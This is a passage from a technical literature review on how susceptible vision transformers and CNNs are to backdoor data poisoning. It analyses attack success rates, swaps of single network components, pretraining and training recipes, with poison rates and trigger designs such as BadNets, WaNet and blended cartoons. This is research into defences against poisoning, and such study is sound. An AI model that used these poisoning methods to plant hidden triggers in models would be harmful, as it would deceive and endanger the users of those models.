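| Another architecture, similar data | 99.7% | 96.2% | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| Another architecture, different data | 99.9% | 99.0% | 93.3% | 87.4% |

When the attacker tunes the trigger on the victim's own architecture, convolutional networks and vision transformers have the same mean attack success rate. The paper's text describes these results as above 99%, which is true of the averages but not of every network. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the rate was 94.3% on VGG13-BN and 93.8% on SimpleViT.

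The transformers look much more robust when the attacker tunes the trigger on another architecture. In the last row, the attack fails on 6.7% of triggered pictures with transformers, about sixty times the 0.1% with CNNs. But Feng and colleagues tuned every trigger in the transformers' lower two rows on a ResNet-34, so the gap may only show that a trigger made for a CNN works less well on a transformer. The paper doesn't name the network on which they tuned the triggers for the CNN victims. If it was another CNN, those triggers didn't have to transfer between families. Tuning a trigger on a ViT and testing it on the three CNNs would show whether the change of family causes the gap. If it does, the CNNs' ASR should also fall to about 93%.

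Some of the differences look like chance. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the ASR on VGG13-BN was 94.3% with a trigger tuned on VGG13-BN and 100.0% with triggers tuned on something else, even though an attacker who knows the victim's architecture should do at least as well as one who doesn't. With only five poisons, the result may depend on which five pictures the attacker chooses. The tables give no error bars, and they don't include the ASR of the trigger on a clean network. That control matters more than usual because a pattern that pulls all pictures towards the same features might cause some misclassifications even without poisoning.

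On TinyImageNet, the transformers lose 0.1 to 1.5 points of clean accuracy and the CNNs lose 2.2 to 7.6, but this gap is probably weak evidence that backdoors are easier to hide in transformers. Ten poisoned images among 100,000 can hardly lower ResNet-34's accuracy by 7.6 points. More likely, the clean and poisoned CNNs were trained differently.

Transformers do not resist every blended trigger that covers the whole image. The DeiTs barely learned the Hello Kitty cartoon at alpha = 0.02, but five poisoned images were enough to implant the Eminence pattern in a ViT with an ASR of 97% or more, and that pattern also covers the whole image. It was probably mixed in several times more strongly than the cartoon, since Feng and colleagues found modest success at a strength of 0.05 and nearly 100% at 0.2.

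### CNN attacks moved to transformers

*TrojViT* disagrees with studies that find transformers easier to backdoor. According to the paper, simply applying an attack designed for CNNs to a ViT gives low clean accuracy and a low ASR. Gong and colleagues agree about the ASR, citing the 2022 preprint by Subramanya, Saha and colleagues. In that preprint, the hidden-trigger attack's ASR on ViT-Base is low compared with what a tailored attack achieves on a transformer, but higher than the same attack's ASR on the three ordinary CNNs. Transformers can therefore be easier to backdoor than CNNs even if attacks designed for CNNs work less well on them than tailored attacks do.

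Gong and colleagues' baselines support *TrojViT*'s claim for only one of three attacks, WaNet. Across their four datasets, the ASR was 92% to 100% with BadNets, 78% to 87% with the hidden-trigger attack and 5% to 20% with WaNet. BadNets, the oldest of the three CNN attacks, needed no adaptation. WaNet also lowered clean accuracy, to 63.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.28% for Gong and colleagues' own attack.

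Doan and colleagues measured a WaNet ASR of 99.99% on DeiT with CIFAR-10, while Gong and colleagues measured 19.67%. Part of the difference could come from Gong and colleagues' use of a single source class. But when they poisoned images from all the other classes, WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 was only 10.07%, so the backdoor had apparently not formed.

Gong and colleagues ran the baselines with published code, and each program may use its own training settings. The clean accuracies suggest that the settings differed. On CIFAR-100, the network poisoned with BadNets classified 94.00% of clean pictures correctly, almost 7 points more than the network poisoned with Gong and colleagues' own attack. WaNet is also easy to run without its disturbed warps, which weakens it. A low ASR for a borrowed attack can therefore reflect how the attack was run, so it's weak evidence that transformers resist that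 attack.

Some attackers change the method when they change the architecture. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 attack on CNNs to vision transformers. They explain that the CNN method does not transfer directly, so for transformers they fit the trigger to neurons in the network's head and give extra weight to the gradients of the neurons that matter most for the target class. Their attacker also controls the training and alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the network. A high ASR on both families shows that the group found a working attack for each, but not how the two families respond to the same attack.

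### Why a high success rate does not give a ranking

One successful attack proves that a network can be backdoored, and attacks have succeeded on both families, even when the attacker could plant only five pictures. To rank the families, we would also need to know where the attacks begin to fail, but researchers who propose an attack have little reason to look for that point or devote space to it.

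Researchers also put most of their effort into the new attack. Suppose two attacks have the same true average ASR of 90% on some network, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, about the scatter in Deng and Zhou's experiments with the white square. Researchers run their own attack with ten settings, keep the best result and run the older attack once. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so they would report about 94.6% for their attack and 90% for the older one. Similarly, if they tuned an attack ten times on a ViT and then ran it once on a ResNet, the ViT would seem 4.6 points easier to backdoor even if the two networks were equally susceptible.

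Readers can't tell how many settings a research group tried, but sometimes a paper's own tables show that its headline number isn't typical. Gong and colleagues report a 96.03% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 as their main result. When they varied the poison rate, the success rate rose from 77.93% at 2% poisoning to 94.46% at 10% and never reached 96.03%. Clean accuracy was also about 3 points lower in those runs, so the training settings probably differed. An attacker who followed the paper might get the headline result or one of the lower ones.

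The choice of poison rate can also favour the new attack. Feng and colleagues list the lowest poison rate at which each attack exceeds 90% ASR. It is 7% for BadNets and the blended attack, 10% for WaNet and 0.05% for Narcissus, a clean-label attack and the strongest of the older methods. But they seem to have run all the attacks at 0.01% for the direct comparison, where Narcissus reached 39.1% ASR on CIFAR-10 and Eminence 99.0%. The comparison shows that Eminence needs fewer poisons, which is a real advantage, but not how the older attacks behave when they work. Running it on a ViT and a ResNet would be equally uninformative about the architectures.

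The list of minimum poison rates is more useful because the ceiling effect can't hide differences in it. But it gives only one figure per attack, apparently for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the default setting. Adding figures for a ViT would make it a comparison of architectures. Eminence's entry is "≤ 0.01%", so the point at which the attack starts to fail is unknown even on the CNN. On CIFAR-10, the only lower settings are four, three, two and one poisoned images. Testing these on all six networks, with several random selections of images for each, would take little compute and could show whether one family can be backdoored with fewer poisoned images.

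## Experiments that replace one component of the network

A ViT and a ResNet differ in how they divide the image, mix information between positions, normalise activations and produce a final feature vector. If one is easier to backdoor, comparing the whole networks can't show which difference is responsible. A cleaner experiment changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. Few such experiments exist, and in most of them something else changed as well.

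### Self-attention replaced by fixed mixing

Subramanya and colleagues took ViT-Small, replaced its self-attention with the mixing layers of ResMLP and trained the new network from scratch on ImageNet. They kept the ViT's normalisation, class token and position information, which ResMLP lacks or handles differently. Then they ran their three attacks on both versions. The ASRs, in percent:

| Attack | ViT-Small with attention | ViT-Small with fixed mixing | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
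|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 69.0 | 54.4 | 14.6 | 0.62 |
| Hidden trigger | 56.2 | 37.4 | 18.8 | 0.76 |
| WaNet | 27.4 | 20.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 |

Clean accuracy also fell, from 78.19% to 72.65%. On both patch attacks, the ViT without attention is between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, as we would expect if attention caused most of the gap between ViTs and those CNNs. Replacing attention removes only about a third of the gap between the ViT and ResMLP under BadNets and just over half under the hidden trigger, so other parts of ResMLP, or its training, must matter as well.

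If the class pairs differ as much here as in the earlier hidden-trigger comparisons, each drop has a standard error of about 6 points. The two patch results would still hold with an error that large, but the WaNet result could easily be chance. The comparison also uses only one trained network of each kind.

Subramanya and colleagues suggest that attention lets a few tokens dominate. Self-attention and fixed mixing both combine tokens by a weighted sum, but only self-attention computes the weights from the image, so only its weights can change when a trigger appears. With 196 tokens and equal scores, each token has a weight of 0.5%. If the trigger's token scores 5 higher than the others, the softmax gives it 43%, and at 8 higher it gets 94%. Under fixed mixing, a token can still have a large influence if its content is unusually large.

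The explanation also assumes that attention trained on clean pictures already favours an odd square. The poison apparently reached only the final layer, as in the main experiment, so it couldn't teach the attention layers to favour the trigger. This assumption is plausible, but the swap doesn't test it. The smaller drop under WaNet fits the explanation, because a warp covers the whole picture and doesn't make any one token stand out.

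In a more direct test, the same group dropped the tokens on which ViT-Base relied most during training, so that the network had to use more of the picture. The hidden-trigger ASR fell from 61.4% to 42.0%, while accuracy on clean source pictures rose from 77.40% to 88.33%. However, 88.33% fits an average over six class pairs but not over ten, so some of the change may come from the choice of pairs.

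### Does a weaker network learn the trigger less well?

The network with fixed mixing is 5.5 points less accurate, so it may learn everything less well, including the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues concede that the robustness may come "at the cost of capacity".

If ASR fell in proportion to clean accuracy, the swap would have lowered it to 64.1% under BadNets, 52.2% under the hidden trigger and 25.5% under WaNet. The measured values are lower in all three cases, and on this assumption the loss of accuracy accounts for between a fifth and a third of each drop. The check is crude, because the relation may not be proportional.

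Weaker features don't obviously protect a network, because a less accurate network usually has smaller margins between the source class and the target, which a trigger can overcome more easily. The comparison between whole networks also gives the accuracy explanation little support, since ResMLP is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 but has an average ASR 14 points lower.

The missing control is to stop training an ordinary ViT-Small when it reaches 72.65% accuracy and attack it in the same way. If the BadNets ASR stayed near 69%, accuracy would not be the cause.

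### A swap in which accuracy doesn't fall

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024) studied a related component, the state-space module, in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*. Vim, an image network, cuts the picture into tokens like a ViT but replaces attention with this module, which reads the tokens in sequence and carries a running memory from one to the next. As in attention, how the module mixes tokens depends on the input. MambaOut uses similar blocks without the module, leaving only gated convolutions, whose outputs the network multiplies by a second signal computed from the same input.

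Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the official ImageNet weights of both networks on poisoned ImageNet, with 2% poison for BadNets and 1% for a blended Hello Kitty:

| Network | Clean accuracy before | BadNets ASR | Accuracy after BadNets | Blend ASR | Accuracy after blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-t | 77.29 | 99.16 | 75.06 | 86.41 | 76.43 |
| MambaOut-t | 78.77 | 35.30 | 78.51 | 73.34 | 78.71 |

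MambaOut has a much lower ASR than Vim even though it is more accurate, so general weakness can't explain its low ASR. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to Vim's memory, which links each patch to those before it. They trained Vim for three epochs and MambaOut for ten. Longer training usually helps a backdoor form, so this difference appears to make the gap more impressive, unless the learning rates also differed.

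The two networks differ in more than the swapped component. MambaOut builds on ConvNeXt, which shrinks the image in stages, whereas Vim uses 16-pixel tokens throughout. A corner patch may therefore align with Vim's tokens in a way it can't with MambaOut's stages, and Yuan and colleagues found that such alignment matters for DeiTs. The gap is also far smaller for the blend than for BadNets (0.8 against 5.4 in log-odds).

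MambaOut doesn't resist every trigger. Lee and colleagues built one from faint dots that recur in every patch, and at a 2% poison rate its attack success rate (ASR) was 98.32% on MambaOut and 97.89% on Vim. The ASR was again lower on MambaOut only when they cut the poison rate to 0.3% and made the dots fainter. At an intensity where the attack still worked on Vim, the ASR on MambaOut was 32.35%.

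They also trained four networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and averaged three runs each. Vim had a higher ASR than MambaOut in 17 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset. But this time MambaOut was the less accurate of the two, and the weak-learner explanation gets its best support from the GTSRB averages:

| Network | Clean accuracy, GTSRB | Average ASR over ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.22 | 80.48 |
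| DeiT-T | 94.10 | 63.42 |
| Vim-t | 91.27 | 61.45 |
| MambaOut-t | 89.30 | 47.62 |

The networks rank in the same order in both columns. On CIFAR-10 they do not, because DeiT-T is more accurate than Vim but has a lower average ASR (62.3% against 71.1%). Four networks are too few to prove much, but when networks are trained from scratch on small datasets, their general ability to learn is a serious alternative to any explanation based on one component.

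### Network size within one family

Capacity is a more precise version of the same rival explanation. A network with spare capacity can fit the trigger as well as the real classes. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalises this with "memorization capacity", roughly the number of extra, irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can memorise on top of the correct classifier. It proves that a successful backdoor poisoning attack exists exactly when this capacity is above zero. The theorem can't rank a ViT against a ResNet, because attacks have succeeded on both, so both must have capacity above zero.

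In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) gradually raised the weight of the poisoned pictures in training from 0 to 1 and plotted the loss on triggered test pictures. The faster the loss falls, the more easily the model learns the backdoor. Models with less regularisation (weaker penalties on complicated solutions) learned the trigger faster, as did models trained for more epochs. Some settings gave a weak backdoor and high accuracy on clean pictures.

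For deep networks, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation pattern as the trigger. With 5% poisoned data and 10 epochs of training, the attack succeeded on 41.6% of pictures for ResNet-18 and 72.0% for ResNet-50. That 30-point gap between two CNNs is larger than any drop from Subramanya and colleagues' attention swap. Training for 50 epochs raised the rates to 52.6% and 80.7%, a gap of 28 points.

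Other families don't follow the same pattern:

| Smaller and larger network | Attack and training | Smaller, ASR | Larger, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | Perturbation pattern, fine-tuned (Cinà and colleagues) | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | BadNets, frozen backbone (Subramanya and colleagues) | 56.2% | 52.4% |
| ViT-Small, ViT-Base | BadNets, frozen backbone (Subramanya and colleagues) | 69.0% | 69.6% |
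| DeiT-T, DeiT-S | 16-pixel aligned square, one epoch (Yuan and colleagues) | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Vim-t, Vim-s | BadNets, fine-tuned (Lee and colleagues) | 99.2% | 82.4% |

Vim-s has almost four times as many weights as Vim-t and is harder to backdoor. Lee and colleagues conclude that size improves robustness, the opposite of what the capacity explanation predicts. But Vim-s also lost only 0.1 points of clean accuracy to BadNets, against 2.2 for Vim-t, so fine-tuning may have changed it less. Size can matter a lot, but larger models are sometimes easier to backdoor and sometimes harder, so no simple rule can correct for this when comparing a ViT and a CNN of different sizes.

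*SoK* (2023) compared four CNNs and found the highest ASR on VGG, which it attributes to VGG's large number of neurons. But VGG also lacks the residual connections of a ResNet, so it is a poor test of the effect of capacity.

### Residual connections and the backdoor activation ratio

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, z_i = f(z_{i-1}) + z_{i-1}, which lets information from early layers pass forward unchanged. Wu and colleagues suspect that these connections also carry and amplify the trigger's signal. Of the three CNNs in their comparison, PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny have residual connections. VGG19-BN has none, and it generally resisted the image-specific triggers best.

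To look for the cause, they defined a backdoor activation ratio for each layer of a trained network:

1. Take a set of images, half of them clean and half with the trigger.
2. For each neuron in the layer, record its activation on every image and pick the k images with the highest activations.
3. Compute the share of those k images that carry the trigger.
4. Take the largest share among all neurons in the layer.

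If one neuron's 100 strongest activations include 95 on triggered images, the layer scores at least 0.95. The ratio can range from 0 to 1, but low values mean little because a neuron that ignores the trigger scores about 0.5, and the best of 512 such neurons would reach about 0.65 by chance at k = 100. This chance maximum is higher in wider layers. The ratio can also miss a trigger that many neurons each detect weakly.

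At a poison rate of 1%, Wu and colleagues found that the ratio, taken over all layers, followed the same order as the ASRs. On VGG19-BN, the ratio varied a lot between attacks and datasets and was sometimes very low even in the last layers, while its curves were steadier on the two residual networks. They rightly call these observations preliminary, because VGG19-BN differs from the other two networks in more than its connections. It is also 13 points less accurate than PreAct-ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, so the weak-learner explanation applies here too.

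Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, tested the connections directly in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the carried-over signal by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

z_i = f(z_{i-1}) + γ z_{i-1}

Applying a small γ to all connections during training reportedly had almost no effect on ASR or clean accuracy, though the paper gives no numbers. If residual connections made backdoors much easier to learn, damping them should have lowered the ASR.

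Damping the connections after training had a larger effect. Reducing γ in one layer of a backdoored network could lower the ASR faster than the clean accuracy, especially in two middle layers. Removing the connection in the critical layer cut the BadNets ASR on CIFAR-10 from 96.96% to zero, but it also cut clean accuracy from 92.02% to 14.30%, close to chance. On GTSRB, the same step removed the BadNets backdoor and lowered accuracy by less than one point. A network trained with a connection may come to depend on it for the backdoor, the real classes or both, so these results don't show that a network built without it would resist the attack. The training experiment is the better guide to susceptibility, and its results go against the hypothesis.

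Even if the hypothesis is correct, it would explain little about how ViTs differ from ResNets, because both have residual connections. *BadRes* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes these connections as indispensable in both CNNs and transformers, and each block of a standard ViT has two. They might help to explain why VGG, which has none, differs from a ResNet.

### Normalisation, token size and the class token

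Batch normalisation, which most ResNets use, rescales activations with statistics gathered over many pictures. ViTs normally use layer normalisation, which works on one picture at a time. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) compared a VGG network with and without batch normalisation. With batch normalisation, ordinary BadNets poisoning still worked well, but the paper's own attack, which plants the backdoor during pretraining, weakened because all its triggers tended to lead to the same class. Batch normalisation therefore doesn't seem to protect a CNN against the kind of poisoning used in the ViT comparisons. The experiment did not test a ViT with batch normalisation or a ResNet with layer normalisation.

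Varying the token size would be informative. A ViT with 8-pixel tokens spreads even an aligned 16-pixel square over four tokens, so the ASR should change if one dominant token drives the patch result. None of the studies above varied token size while holding the rest of the network fixed. Replacing a ViT's class token with an average over all tokens would also be informative, but none of the studies tested that change alone either. PatchConv, a convolutional network, comes closest, but Subramanya and colleagues compared it with ResNets and not with a version of itself that averages.

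## How pretraining, fine-tuning and training recipe change the comparison

The reverse of a component swap is to keep the network fixed and change its training. This experiment matters because the ViTs and CNNs in most comparisons differ in pretraining data, training recipe and how well the fine-tuning schedule suits them. If changing the schedule can move a single network's ASR by 10 points or more, a 2-point gap between two architectures is weak evidence about either.

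### Pretraining and the labels of the poisons

Whether pretraining helps or hinders a backdoor probably depends on how the attacker labels the poisons. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, pushes up the score of a picture's label with a strength of 1 - p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. Suppose that soon after fine-tuning starts, a pretrained network gives the labels of clean pictures a probability of 0.95, so the push from each clean picture is 0.05. A dirty-label poison still shows its original object, so the network might give the false label a probability of 0.01, which makes the push 0.99. At a poison rate of 1%, the poisons supply 17% of the total push (0.0099 of 0.0594).

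A network that started from random weights might still be at 0.4 on clean pictures at that point, where the poisons supply only 1.6%. It catches up once it has learned the real classes, so pretraining should help a dirty-label backdoor most when the victim trains only briefly.

The argument reverses for clean-label poisons. Their labels match their content, so the training gradient is only 0.05 for the pretrained network, against 0.6 for the untrained one, and training does little to teach the pretrained network the trigger.

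Pretraining also determines which patterns the features respond to, and when the backbone is frozen, a backdoor's success depends almost entirely on those features. A network pretrained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of images, must preserve local detail and might learn a small trigger more easily than one pretrained to classify objects. None of the main comparisons between ViTs and CNNs tests this, and none compares the same network pretrained on ImageNet and on ImageNet-21k.

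The direct evidence on dirty labels comes from CNNs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* compares two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with BadNets triggers, one initialized with ImageNet weights and the other randomly. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the poisoned images are fairly isolated in the pretrained network but mixed with the clean images in the randomly initialized one. This is consistent with the idea that a pretrained network can treat triggered images as a separate group without disturbing the real classes. But such plots distort distances, and the paper gives no ASR for the pretrained ResNet-18.

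In the same paper, a VGG-16 that started from ImageNet weights reached an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 with a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, and so did a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with BadNets. Because both models reached the maximum ASR, these results can't show whether pretraining made a difference.

The clean-label prediction has better support. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* attacks a version of CIFAR-10 whose classes have very unequal sizes. Its supplement includes a ViT pretrained on ImageNet and, in another table, a network it doesn't name, which is probably a ResNet-18. The average ASRs, in percent:

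| Attack | Label on the poisons | Pretrained ViT | Unnamed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware (a separate trigger for each picture) | False | 96.08 | 93.31 |
| WaNet | False | 95.49 | 95.90 |
| Label-consistent (checkerboards in the corners) | Correct | 14.37 | 67.93 |
| Sinusoidal signal (faint stripes) | Correct | 27.64 | 69.19 |

The two dirty-label attacks work about equally well on both networks, but the two clean-label attacks mostly fail on the ViT. The ViT is also about 11 to 15 percentage points more accurate on clean images, as we would expect from a network that can classify images with less help from a trigger.

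The two columns differ in architecture as well as pretraining, and the tables group the classes differently before averaging. Each clean-label result also has other possible explanations. The label-consistent attack first perturbs the poisoned images to make their content harder to recognise, and perturbations computed on one network may not confuse a ViT. The sinusoidal attack has no such step, so its failure is better evidence for the pretraining explanation. However, its stripes are smooth and broad, and the ViTs in BackdoorBench also failed to learn the benchmark's low-frequency trigger, so the cause may instead be that ViTs are bad at learning smooth patterns.

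Clean-label results can also differ widely between CNNs. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the label-consistent attack reached 94.73% on ResNet-18 and 45.89% on PreAct-ResNet18, which has the same layers in a slightly different order.

### What the BackdoorBench networks started from

BackdoorBench's ViT-B/16 is 3 percentage points more accurate than its PreAct-ResNet18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. A ViT of that size would normally do much worse than a ResNet if trained only on 50,000 small images, so it almost certainly started from pretrained weights. Wu and colleagues say only that they used "the basic training setting for each model" and no extra training tricks. The BackdoorBench README lists the architectures but not their starting weights.

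*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* builds its code on the first version of BackdoorBench and starts its ViT from ImageNet weights. The paper attributes the ViT's higher accuracy compared with networks such as ResNet-18 to this pretraining. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the benchmark's own ViT also started from ImageNet weights.

Results from Doan and colleagues suggest how much pretraining could matter. Their pretrained ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 96.77% on CIFAR-10 and 68.67% on TinyImageNet, even with BadNets poison in the training data. The benchmark's PreAct-ResNet18, trained without poison, had 93.65% and 57.81%. The 3-point difference on CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than the benchmark's gap between the ViT and PreAct-ResNet18, and the 11-point difference on TinyImageNet is over half of the 19-point gap there. Doan and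 colleagues may have used larger input images or a better recipe, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference. Still, PreAct-ResNet18 seems to have started from random weights, and much of the ViT's advantage in clean accuracy seems to come from its pretraining.

It is harder to tell whether ConvNeXt-tiny was pretrained. On TinyImageNet it is 8 points more accurate than PreAct-ResNet18, which fits a network pretrained on ImageNet, since TinyImageNet's classes come from ImageNet and pretraining should help most there. But on CIFAR-10 it is less accurate than PreAct-ResNet18, and its 92.4% would be low for a pretrained network of that size. The code is public, and anyone who plans to use the benchmark to compare architectures should first check how it builds each network.

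If the ViT was pretrained and PreAct-ResNet18 was not, any difference between their ASRs reflects both the architecture and the starting weights. By the argument about dirty labels, pretraining should have helped the ViT learn the backdoor in most of the benchmark's attacks. Yet some of the ViTs reached ASRs of only 40% to 70% at a poison rate of 1%, perhaps because their fine-tuning schedule was short.

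Karayalçin and colleagues write that they used "pretrained models" from BackdoorBench, meaning networks that the benchmark had already trained on poisoned data. Their use of the word doesn't mean that the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

Two other studies use networks pretrained on the same dataset, ImageNet-21k. Doan and colleagues say they chose shared pretraining because large ViTs and BiT overfit when trained from scratch on small datasets. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024), which attacks pretrained transformers, uses ImageNet-21k weights for its ViT, Swin transformer and ConvNeXt. These three networks differ in number of weights and feature vector length, and the paper takes its attack's success on all of them as a sign that the attack is robust to architecture. Using the same pretraining dataset removes one difference between the networks but leaves their size and training recipe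 unmatched.

### Epochs, learning rate and trained layers

The victim's choice of which layers to train can matter more than the choice of architecture. The baseline attacks in *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) include training the network from scratch on poisoned data, fine-tuning a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and training only a new linear output layer on that ViT. When Subramanya and colleagues trained every weight of ViT-Small on poisoned data instead of only the final layer, the BadNets ASR rose by 29 points, more than the gap between ViT-Base and any of the three CNNs in their main BadNets comparison. None of these studies unfreezes a few layers at a time, so it's unclear whether the ASR rises gradually or jumps once a certain layer is trained.

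Longer training generally raises the ASR. When Cinà and colleagues trained their pretrained CNNs for 50 epochs instead of 10, the ASR rose by 11 points on ResNet-18 and 9 on ResNet-50. The effect also depends on the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues trained DeiT-S and Swin-S for 5 epochs with BadNets and 20 with WaNet, so the models processed 50,000 patched examples but 200,000 warped ones to reach a high ASR. Researchers who stopped after 5 epochs in both cases might well have concluded that transformers resist warping.

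CNNs, too, need more time to learn faint triggers. When Wu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the blended and sinusoidal triggers, the loss on the poisoned pictures fell faster at higher poison rates and with stronger triggers. Under the same conditions, the network less often forgot poisoned pictures, meaning that it classified them according to their label after one epoch and wrongly after the next. A short training schedule therefore makes faint triggers harder to learn for any architecture. Yuan and colleagues observed that ResNets learned a blended trigger in one epoch and DeiTs didn't. This could still be a real difference in learning speed, but such a difference may disappear with longer training.

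*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* adds a two-layer side branch to a small residual network, running straight from the image to the classifier, and averages the predictions of the branch and the main network. In the first epochs on poisoned CIFAR-10, the side branch had higher ASR and lower clean accuracy than the main network. After one epoch, many BadNets images still lay near their true classes in the main network's features. But the main network also learns the backdoor if ordinary training continues, so a test after one epoch would have wrongly suggested that it resists the trigger.

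The same paper fine-tuned three sizes of ViT on ImageNet with BadNets poison, which gives the clearest example of a schedule that suits one network and not another. The ASRs, in percent:

| Poison rate | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 97.02 |
| 10% | 97.89 | 98.12 | 97.27 |

At a 1% poison rate, the backdoor forms only in ViT-Base, while at 10% ViT-Base has the lowest ASR of the three, by less than a percentage point. At 1%, either a CNN or a ViT could therefore have the higher ASR, depending on the ViT's size. Clean accuracy barely depends on the poison rate. The two smaller networks' clean accuracies (71.21% and 79.10%) are close to those of Yuan and colleagues' DeiT-T and DeiT-S.

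The optimiser might explain why size matters so much. The three networks have the same depth but represent each token with 192, 384 and 768 numbers. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, so one step can change the output of a neuron with n inputs of typical size s by up to about nηs. That is four times as much with 768 inputs as with 192. At the same learning rate, ViT-Base would therefore learn the backdoor in fewer steps than ViT-Tiny. If this is right, ViT-Tiny should learn the trigger at 1% with a learning rate about four times higher or with correspondingly more epochs. The paper doesn't test this, and ViT-Base may instead have learned better features in pretraining.

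The same poison rate can also have different effects depending on the learning rate and number of epochs. At 1% poison in ImageNet, the attack failed on Yuan and colleagues' DeiT-T and succeeded on Liu and colleagues' ViT-Base. But Liu and colleagues trained for 20 times as many epochs at twice the learning rate, so the product of learning rate and poisoned examples processed was 40 times larger for ViT-Base. This product is only a rough guide, since batch size and optimiser matter too, but a fortyfold difference is too large to ignore when comparing the two results.

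Training a CNN from scratch gives the attacker more choice about when to insert the backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) assumes an attacker who adds malicious code to the victim's training program instead of poisoning the data. When a network was trained on ImageNet from scratch, the code stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2, close to the end of training. The backdoor still reached 99% accuracy, and clean accuracy stayed at 65.3%. A CNN therefore doesn't need to be trained on the trigger from the beginning, which fits the idea that a backdoor is easiest to learn once the network has nearly learned the real classes.

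The same paper fine-tuned a ResNet-18 whose starting clean accuracy was 69.1%, using Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 for 5 epochs. Yuan and colleagues' ResNet-18 had the same starting accuracy and learning rate, so they may have reused these settings, including Adam, and shortened the training to one epoch.

### Mixup, CutMix and the rest of the recipe

Mixup and CutMix are two common ways of varying the training pictures. Mixup blends two pictures, a and b, and their labels in the same proportion:

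x = λa + (1 - λ)b

Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. The published recipe for training DeiT on ImageNet includes both, while the older standard recipe for ResNets includes neither. So comparing the usual DeiT and ResNet weights also means comparing two training recipes.

Mixup spreads a dirty-label backdoor over more training pictures but makes the trigger fainter. At a poison rate of 1%, about 2% of the mixed pictures contain some poison, because either of the two pictures being mixed can be the poisoned one. If λ is 0.5, the trigger has half its strength and the target class has half the label, but the trigger still consistently predicts the target. A white square on a dark background becomes grey and is still easy to detect, whereas a cartoon blended at alpha = 0.02 changes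 a pixel by at most about 2.5 brightness levels instead of 5. Mixup should therefore weaken faint triggers more than patches.

CutMix can weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. If a rectangle from a clean picture covers 25% of a poisoned picture, including the corner with the trigger, the trigger is gone but the picture keeps 75% of the target label. If a rectangle of that size containing the trigger is pasted into a clean picture, the trigger comes with only 25% of the target label.

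These techniques can also matter before the attack, during pretraining. A blended trigger is mathematically a Mixup of a photograph and a cartoon. Pretraining with Mixup teaches a network to change its prediction by only about 2% when another picture makes up 2% of the image, so it nearly ignores faint overlays. This could be part of the reason that Yuan and colleagues' DeiTs hardly learned the cartoon at alpha = 0.02, in which case the cause would be the training recipe and not self-attention. This explanation is untested, but someone could test it by repeating the blended attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one of the public ResNet-50s trained with Mixup and CutMix. If the recipe is the cause, the Mixup-trained ResNet should have a much lower ASR.

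There is some evidence that the two techniques protect a transformer against a different attack, called targeted poisoning. Peery studied it in *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2023 University of Oregon thesis. The attacker adds subtle patterns to training pictures so that the trained network misclassifies one specific picture. This isn't a backdoor attack, because there is no trigger and the attacker can't make the network misclassify other pictures at will.

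Peery extended Witches' Brew, which alters the poisoned pictures so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on a chosen picture with a wrong label. He added rules for choosing which pictures to poison and attacked a DeiT during fine-tuning on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Limiting the attacker to a few of the square patches in each picture reduced the success rate more than limiting the number of poisoned pictures did. Choosing the patches with the most influence through the attention layers restored some of the success rate, but choosing pictures with large gradients helped more. Mixup and CutMix were an effective defence, and Peery recommends them for security-critical uses.

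The result may not hold for backdoors. The patterns in Peery's attack depend on precise pixel values, which mixing disturbs, whereas a white square is a simple signal that recurs in every poisoned picture. An attacker with a blended trigger can also strengthen it at test time. Peery attacked only DeiT, so the thesis can't show whether Mixup protects transformers more than CNNs.

Smaller changes to the recipe can also affect the ASR. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* tested logit adjustment, which corrects the class scores for unequal class sizes. The adjustment raised clean accuracy considerably but lowered the average ASR of the input-aware attack from 93.31% to 88.76%, possibly because it moves the boundaries between classes. It may have strengthened the sinusoidal attack, which reached 84.12% with the adjustment and 69.19% without it. The results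 with and without the adjustment come from tables that group the target classes differently, so part of each difference may come from the averaging.

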